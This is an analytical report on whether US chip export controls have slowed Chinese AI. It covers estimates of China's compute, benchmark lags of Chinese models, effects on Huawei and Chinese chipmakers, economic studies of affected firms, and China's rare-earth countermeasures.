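American chips offer the most independence because they work for years after a cutoff, but the Trump administration wants to sell them in a package with models, security and applications. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer these packages to foreign buyers with help from federal financing agencies. The program aims to make American technology the world's standard before Chinese companies can offer an alternative. A buyer of the full package depends on Washington for the models as well as the chips, and after June 2026 it will want to know what happens if it loses access to the models.

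Chinese chips would avoid that dependence, but Huawei has few to spare for export. Open Chinese models are easier to get. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, and nobody can revoke a copy that a government has downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers compared K3's hacking skills with those of leading closed models. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than the testers did.

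An open model still needs hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 linked chips for K3, a small purchase for a government, but advanced American chips now require a license in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. Woodward and Rogoyski also consider open models more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that nearly all of these countries cannot afford to train a frontier model at home, because the cost grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They recommend that small and middle powers aim to control where and how models run, keep open models in reserve, pool computing power with neighbors and negotiate guaranteed access to American models. That guarantee would have to come from the US government, because one from the developer alone would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic had to obey the order.

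## How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Analysts can estimate China's compute to within a factor of two or three, and the lag of its best models behind American ones to within a few months. Estimating how much of the compute gap or the model lag the controls caused is much harder, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with free access to chips.

### How much compute China has

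In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a companion article gives 2.7 million). About 1.03 million of these were rented abroad, 900,000 made in China, 460,000 legally imported and 450,000 smuggled. The 90% range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mainly because renting and smuggling are hard to track.

The ChinaTalk companion article, by a different author, starts from the work that China's chips do:

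*Stock* = (*I* ÷ 0.55 + *T*) ÷ *u*

Here *I* is the number of H100-equivalents that would have to run nonstop to answer every request (237,000), and 0.55 is the share of time that chips in service spend answering requests. *T* is the number needed for training (128,000), and *u* is the share of all China's chips that are working at a given moment, which the article puts at 20%:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

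The two results were compared only after both were finished, but their match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the 20% is an informed guess. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. A figure as low as 20% also seems at odds with reports of a chip shortage, though both can be true if many chips are in transit, in reserve, or in clusters too small or unreliable for training.

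| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Method | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side, April 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8) | Adds up known and estimated sources of chips | Included |
| ChinaTalk, demand side, April 2026 | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6) | Divides the workload by the share of chips in use | Included |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 1.9 million | Adds smuggled chips to legal imports and domestic output | Left out |
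| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million | Implied by its estimate that 1.2 million rented units are a fifth | Included |
| United States, for comparison | About 14 million | 72% of a world total of 20 million | Counted where the chips are |

Epoch AI's figure follows from its smuggling report, which states that known diversions equal about a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply and that smuggling adds about 660,000. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's April count falls to 1.8 million, nearly the same as Epoch AI's figure. That is about 9% of the world total, close to the 10% share that Epoch AI derived from customs records and domestic production since 2022. Counted by where chips are located, then, the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China.

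An official Chinese figure is similar. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

Other counts are lower because they measure something different. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as American.

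The total for late 2026 is less certain. Adding Huawei's output for the year and ChinaTalk's newer rental figure to the April count gives nearly 4 million, not counting newly smuggled chips or output from other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts disagree even about domestic output. IFP estimated that a million chips, mostly H200s, would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects 870,000 from Huawei alone.

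Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out memory bandwidth, which is one of China's strengths. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which match only 224,000 H100s in processing power but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. China is therefore much shorter of compute for training than for answering users' queries.

China is also short of very large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as many as Colossus 2. In theory, that is enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about four months. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 in early 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than ChinaTalk's April count of all the chips in China.

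### How far the best Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag grows and shrinks as new models come out. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025, about four months after American models reached that level. Later models that year from Moonshot and DeepSeek scored no higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap of nearly nine points equals seven or eight months of progress.

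The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam items. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then looks for the date when an American model first reached the same ability as the Chinese model. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

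Newer evaluations give similar or somewhat shorter lags:

| Chinese model | Released | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Matches GPT-5 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Matches GPT-5.2 overall (CAISI) | 6 months |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Matches Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking skills (CAISI) | 4 months |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Trails Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
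| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late 2026 | 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis) | Not converted |

The GLM-5.2 results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) (Z.ai is also known as Zhipu). The last two rows come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports results from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

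A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months, or eight points. At the leaders' earlier pace, eight points would have taken about seven months. The leaders seem to have sped up, so the shorter lag did not mean that the gap in capability had narrowed.

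### Why other tests show a smaller gap

Press reports often give much smaller gaps, measured as a percentage of a test score. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's annual AI Index. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. In November, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28% below Fable 5.2.

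Part of that jump comes from new American models and from Artificial Analysis's changes to its index. But a percentage is also of little use when a test is too easy. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's broader set put it eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to produce that result. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, but newer American models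 had pushed it to ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

The gap is wider on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in a web browser's code into an attack. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason. A distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of question and worse on long, unusual tasks, but the test results alone are not enough to establish that this happened to K3.

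Even a perfect test of ability would not measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country has an advantage. Testers also compare released models, so the measured lag leaves out laboratories' unreleased work.

### Signs of a chip shortage

Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. They applied to buy about 3.4 million through BIS licenses, more than ChinaTalk's April estimate of their entire stock. Buyers also pay smugglers 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for servers. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that in January 2026 industry leaders lowered expectations of overtaking the United States and pointed to the compute gap.

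DeepSeek's case is the most detailed, because someone leaked a transcript of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions in July 2026. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that such a fleet could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran the small V4-Flash model, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with V4-Pro. They put demand at 3 to 10 trillion, not counting DeepSeek's free chat service. If DeepSeek had no other chips for this work, it could not meet demand at the upper end of that range with V4-Pro alone. They estimate that V4-Flash already handles about 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic.

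Chip shortages also affect release dates. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has pushed back its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips had already delayed its next model in 2025.

Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia chips, but more slowly. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find Meituan's account technically plausible and estimate that the run took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as V4-Pro's main run. LongCat 2.0 ranks well below the leading models.

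They also estimate that a run the size of K3's would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, with a range of 33 to 146, and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. The final run often uses a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. If it used a fifth, the whole program would take about eight months on the Huawei cluster and less than one on the Nvidia cluster, and a smaller share would make both longer. The difference is a rough measure of how much losing all Nvidia chips would slow development. It doesn't measure Moonshot's actual delay, because the company still appears to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

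### Money, people and strategy

Chinese developers have less money than American ones as well as fewer chips, so the chip shortage alone does not prove that chips explain the lag. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Caixin Global, citing the Stanford report, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than American ones.

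A lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because companies that pay a smuggler's markup could afford more chips at the ordinary price. The two causes also reinforce each other, since a company without enough chips serves fewer customers, earns less and looks like a worse investment.

The effect of the controls is just as hard to separate from the effect of a talent gap. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay around an eighth as much as American ones. Qian adds that researchers have less freedom to try new ideas where compute is scarce, which makes Chinese laboratories less attractive. The controls may therefore have caused some of the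 talent gap.

Data matters more than it used to. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. Post-training needs specialized tasks and expert-written examples, and China's industry for producing them is younger. Electricity is the only input that does not help explain the lag, because China generates about twice as much as the United States.

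Some of the difference is a choice. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American labs as using plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese labs accept somewhat lower performance to use less compute. That strategy could be a response to the controls or to smaller budgets, or a sensible way to compete on price. V4-Pro cost less to run than the closest American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons.

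### Rules that took years to bite

Chinese developers could still buy good chips after the first chip rule of October 2022. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies legally bought 460,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and AMD, about 400,000 of them after that rule, as A800s, H800s, H20s and AMD's MI308X. During that period, BIS tightened the rules twice, then loosened them.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new compute when H20 exports were paused, so a serious shortage of legal Nvidia chips probably began only in 2025. Stockpiled memory kept Huawei's production going into 2026, smugglers brought in better chips, and renting abroad stayed mostly legal until November 2026. Good chips also stay useful for about four years. The seven-month average lag since 2023 was therefore mostly measured while the controls had large gaps, and it is weak evidence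 of what tight controls would do.

Recent events happened too close together to separate their effects. Artificial Analysis's figures show a wider gap in November 2026, the month BIS restricted renting. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the rule cannot explain its lag. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such defenses. New American models arrived at the same time. Operators have until February 2027 to get licenses for existing leases, so any early effect of the rule must come from companies and lenders acting ahead of the deadline.

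### What a sound comparison would need

The controls' effect is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them. Estimating the lag without controls requires a baseline from before the controls, a comparison group that did not face them, or a model of how much more compute China would have had and how much that compute would have improved its AI.

Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no baseline from before the controls. A comparison group is also hard to find. France's Mistral could buy chips freely, yet its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the Epoch AI index in May 2025, shortly after Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 139.4. The margins of error overlap slightly. Free access to chips is not enough to keep a company near the frontier, but Mistral also has less money than Alibaba, so the comparison cannot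 isolate the effect of the controls.

Jin and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They tracked how often developers copied ("forked") language-model software on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy events. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This is evidence that Chinese developers turned to open software when access to American technology became uncertain. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association, and fork counts do not measure how good Chinese models became.

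The delay therefore has to be modeled. If Chinese developers would have had *k* times as much compute without controls, the delay is ln *k* ÷ ln *G* years, which is the formula for a follower's lag with *k* in place of *R*. With *G* at 12.5, as in the earlier example, each doubling of compute adds about 3.3 months to the delay. The license applications give a rough value for *k*. Delivering all 3.4 million chips would have raised China's compute from 2.8 to 6.2 million H100-equivalents, so *k* would be 2.2 and the delay 3.7 months, about half the average lag.

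This figure could be too low because it leaves out the chips Huawei would have made with free access to TSMC and foreign memory. With *k* at 5, the delay would be almost eight months. The figure could also be too high, because companies may request more chips than they expect to get, and Nvidia could not have supplied them all at once.

Capability also does not rise with compute as smoothly as the formula implies. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for the Qwen3 reasoning model released the same month. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the index, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier. Alibaba's researchers may have been more efficient or learned from stronger models.

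### Two readings of the same gaps

People who think the controls are failing point to the small American lead in models. After four years of rules meant to make that lead as large as possible, it is somewhere between four and eight months. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that K3 had "all but erased" it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only at parity with China in AI models. Critics argue that if dominance in chips does not produce dominance in models, the controls impose costs on American companies and their allies without achieving much. LongCat adds to this case because a Chinese company built a very large model without the chips that the rules withhold.

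People who think the controls are working point to China's shortage of compute. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that the shortage will grow more acute because China's demand is growing exponentially. In ChinaTalk's demand model, if the use of AI in China grew fivefold during 2026, in line with recent global growth, the country would need about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, roughly two to three times what it appears to have. On this view, a lag of a few months is to be expected while Chinese developers can copy methods, distill better models and rent American chips. The shortage should first limit how many people and businesses can use the models, and later the quality of the models themselves.

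Each side has picked the gap that suits it. A short lag is weak evidence of failure, because until recently the controls left Chinese developers with many good chips. A growing compute gap is weak evidence of success, because American companies would outspend Chinese ones anyway and the purpose of the controls is to limit what China can do with AI. Some observations over the next year or two should favor one reading over the other:

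| Observation | If the controls hold China back | If they matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap on unpublished tests | Widens as leases end and old chips wear out | Stays about the same |
| Price of Nvidia chips in China | Stays well above the price elsewhere | Falls toward the price elsewhere |
| Laboratories that lose rented clusters | Fall behind Chinese rivals that keep Nvidia chips | Keep up with them |
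| Share of China's chips in use | Much higher than 20% | Near 20%, with usable chips standing idle |

The comparison among Chinese laboratories is the most useful of these, because the loss of rented chips will hurt some laboratories much more than others, while defenses against distillation and faster American progress affect them all. It will work only if researchers learn how much each laboratory rented. BIS will receive some of that information in license applications for existing leases, but it normally keeps those applications confidential.

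## Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Even if the controls slow Chinese AI laboratories, they could help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor from the Chinese market. If so, the United States may be gaining a few months' lead in AI models while creating a lasting rival in chips.

### How a ban could help Huawei

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known proponent of the view that the controls speed up China's chip industry. In a statement to Congress in early December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei a "protected home market" where it can grow and develop its own standards, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*. He also said that national security must limit what Nvidia sells. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that members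 of the Trump administration share his view and that Nvidia has a financial reason to hold it.

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips pays Huawei instead and helps it improve its software. Some companies may switch before a ban applies to them. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, an opinion piece, argues that nobody can plan a billion-dollar business around a technology that the next rule may make unavailable.

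Sales figures fit the argument that the controls speed up China's chip industry. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew to almost five times its year-earlier level at the chip designer MetaX and almost 19 times at its competitor Moore Threads, Global Times reports. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in the first half of the year. Investors also seem to expect the controls to help Chinese chipmakers. On November 17, the day after the US government released its rule on rented chips, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

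These companies are growing from a small base, however. MetaX and Moore Threads each took in about 1.5 billion yuan (roughly $230 million) in the quarter, while Nvidia's data-center business takes in about $110 billion. Some of their growth would have happened without the controls, because the world market for AI chips grew by more than 80% in the first half of 2026.

The controls' effect on software may last longest. China has about half of the world's AI developers, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Global Times reports that developers are turning to compatibility layers, programs that let code written for one company's chips run on another's. Each improvement to these programs makes it easier to switch away from Nvidia, though it should also make it easier to switch back.

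The controls deprive American companies of revenue that could pay for research. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to nothing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He valued that market at $50 billion. Nvidia's data-center business now earns about $440 billion a year, so winning the whole Chinese market would add a little over a tenth. Nvidia can sell most of its chips elsewhere, so it loses less from a closed market than a company with spare capacity would.

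### Why demand alone does not build the industry

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. According to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese capacity for older kinds of chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and reached about half of the world's total. The controls never stopped China from importing such chips, so this growth did not depend on a ban on them.

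CSIS gives three reasons why Chinese companies now buy these older chips at home: they want protection against future controls, the government presses them to buy domestic chips, and those chips have become competitive. The controls therefore add to a trend that had other causes, and nobody has measured by how much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese are "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He expects this to take many years, and he thinks American chips would only give China a boost in the meantime. Amodei has an interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

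The more practical reply is that extra demand helps a chipmaker only if it can make more chips:

*Sales* = min(*demand*, *capacity*)

Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so sending it another customer does not increase its sales this year. Money cannot quickly relieve its shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography machines, but it helps over several years because higher prices pay for new plants, engineers and trial runs. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026 and is running a pilot 5-nanometer line, both with older DUV machines.

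The chip controls send customers to Huawei, but the tool controls keep it from serving them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the tool restrictions have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking, while the chip restrictions have not prevented Chinese laboratories from producing highly competitive models. The argument that controls backfire by speeding up China's chip industry is therefore weaker against the two sets of controls together than against a ban on chip sales alone.

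In the longer run, the controls may speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools. When Chinese plants could buy freely from ASML, they had little reason to risk their output on untested Chinese machines. Now that the controls limit those purchases, they have a reason to try them. If Chinese toolmakers succeed, the limit on China's chipmaking capacity will loosen, though probably not before 2030.

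Selling chips would also give Chinese laboratories compute immediately. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Anyone who favors selling on that scale has to believe the sales would hold Huawei back enough to outweigh a gain of two to three years.

### When Beijing turned the chips down

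In 2025 and 2026 Washington allowed sales it had previously blocked, which comes close to testing Huang's argument. If American chips draw customers away from Huawei, Chinese companies should have gone back to Nvidia. Many wanted to and applied for millions of chips, but their own government held them back.

After the United States agreed to license the H20, Chinese regulators at first discouraged purchases. Tom's Hardware reported that by November 2025 Beijing had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had no plans to ship any to China.

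According to AI Central, American conditions required Nvidia's H200 chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad. Buyers could not obey both governments, and the chips got stuck at customs. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. According to The Korea Times, Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Beijing let in some chips starting that month, but Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

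Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips suggest that Chinese officials agree with Huang that American chips take customers from Huawei. But the limits also undermine his conclusion that Washington can keep China dependent by selling. Louis-Vincent Gave of the financial firm Gavekal compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who hooks customers to gain power over them. That approach fails if the customer's government sees the danger and limits the supply. For much of this period Beijing kept out Nvidia chips that American rules allowed, so those rules were not the only thing protecting Huawei's market.

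McGuire read Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Events since then fit his reading only partly. Within months Washington offered a much better chip, the H200, but Beijing restricted that one too. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or it may have wanted to let in enough Nvidia chips for its leading laboratories while leaving most of the market to domestic suppliers. The second motive would explain why it admitted some H200s and held back others.

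The offer of H200s came too late to show whether the original controls sped up China's drive for independence. By 2025 Chinese officials had lived with the controls for almost three years and had good reason to distrust American supply. If they turned the chips down because of that distrust, the controls did speed up the drive, and selling H200s could not undo that. The episode is better evidence about whether to loosen the controls now, since it suggests that doing so would win back only as much of the market as Beijing permits.

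### Studies of affected companies

Economists have measured the costs to American firms more precisely than the benefits to Chinese ones. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), examines what happens to American suppliers when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compares each supplier, from three years before the listing to three years after, with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. Before the listings, the two groups had similar trends in their customer relationships.

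| Outcome for American suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | 2.5% lower than a standard model predicts |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by a quarter of its average |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New Chinese customers | 60–68% fewer |
| American customers | No significant change |

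The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. The suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared those companies would pass goods on. Within three years, they had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

These losses only partly support the claim that the controls deprive American research of funding. The suppliers cut jobs but did not significantly cut capital spending, and the main results do not cover research budgets. The share-price data also end in 2022 and cover only listed companies, so they do not measure the cost of the China-wide chip limits of October 2022.

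The listed Chinese companies coped better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Third-country suppliers that already sold to them earned more after the listing. Crosignani and colleagues cite the example of ASML, which sold lithography machines to listed companies for years before the Dutch government restricted its exports.

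Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found a similar shift in monthly trade data. After the US imposed controls on China, US chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. American toolmakers have factories abroad, so some of Singapore's extra exports may come from them.

The strongest evidence that controls stimulate Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 rule that restricted US exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly excluded. Chinese firms that lost access imported much less of the controlled products. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Their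 patents in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%.

This is close to what the backfire argument predicts, but more research does not guarantee a working substitute. Patents and research budgets are better measures of a firm's effort than of its ability to make the product it used to import. The comparison with AI chips is also loose, because the 2022 rules cut Chinese firms off from far more of what they need to turn an invention into a product.

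Another patent study, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), points partly the other way. It reports that American applications for patents in China fell by 12% to 40% in fields affected by US restrictions, compared with other fields. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, which the paper attributes to a shrinking American market that gave them less reason to innovate. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because filings abroad may fall while research at home rises. But a company that loses foreign customers or research partners may well invent less.

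Other work looks at the wider cost to the United States. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, reports that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a complete break in semiconductor trade with China. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants the controls kept to a minimum. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, but mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion.

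In that model, most of the lost sales would go to American allies. That shift is harder for advanced AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule also stops TSMC and Samsung from supplying them to China. Chinese buyers have to turn to smugglers or domestic suppliers, so the chip controls probably direct more demand to Chinese companies than the older controls did, although the replacements are worse than the American products.

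### China's controls on minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and it supplies gallium and germanium, which go into chips and weapons. The main steps on both sides, as reported by NDTV Profit's *China To Suspend Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025), The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), were these:

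| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Chip controls in force since October 2022 | Begins controlling exports of certain minerals |
| December 2024 | Restricts more chipmaking tools and HBM | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs | Controls seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Issues the Affiliates Rule | Greatly expands its rare-earth controls |
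| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the ban and the October controls |
| November 9, 2026 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 | Extends its rare-earth suspension to the same date |
| November 16–24, 2026 | Restricts rented chips | Threatens countermeasures, then extends the suspension of its ban to January 27, 2027 |

Not all of this was a response to chip controls. Observers widely saw the December 2024 ban as retaliation for those controls, but the April 2025 controls came during a tariff dispute, and NDTV Profit also attributes the October 2025 controls to tariffs.

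China's October 2025 controls, like American ones, applied to goods made in other countries. Tom's Hardware reports that they covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A $100,000 machine would have been covered if it contained $100 worth of them.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. China promised general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to The National Law Review. The United States halved its fentanyl-related tariffs on Chinese goods and dropped a threatened 100% increase. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China has kept its ordinary licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use.

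According to The Business Times, the truce also rested on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as minerals kept flowing. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips then broke the American side of the bargain. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. A week later, the ministry still extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

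China's restraint has limited the damage so far, but even a threat to cut off minerals that Beijing does not carry out gives American officials a reason to delay or weaken controls. These threats can also backfire on Beijing, because each one encourages buyers to develop other sources. In November, Trump was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on any single supplier.

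### The Affiliates Rule as a bargaining chip

The Affiliates Rule shows how China's leverage has affected the controls. The Entity List names particular companies, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule, published on September 30, 2025, closed that gap for firms at least half owned by listed companies. It adds listed companies' stakes together, so a server maker owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would face the same license requirements as its owners.

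The rule extending end-user controls to affiliates was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, and scheduled it to return automatically the next day. BIS expected to receive 245 fewer license applications during the year, a figure that leaves out sales companies would have abandoned without applying. The suspension matters more for chipmaking tools and ordinary goods than for advanced AI chips, which need a license for China regardless of the buyer.

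Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that BIS gave no substantive reason for the two-month extension, but that the extension matches the truce, under which Washington suspended the rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth controls. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not considered public comments on the rule or changed its text. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return when the extension ends, just as China's pause expires.
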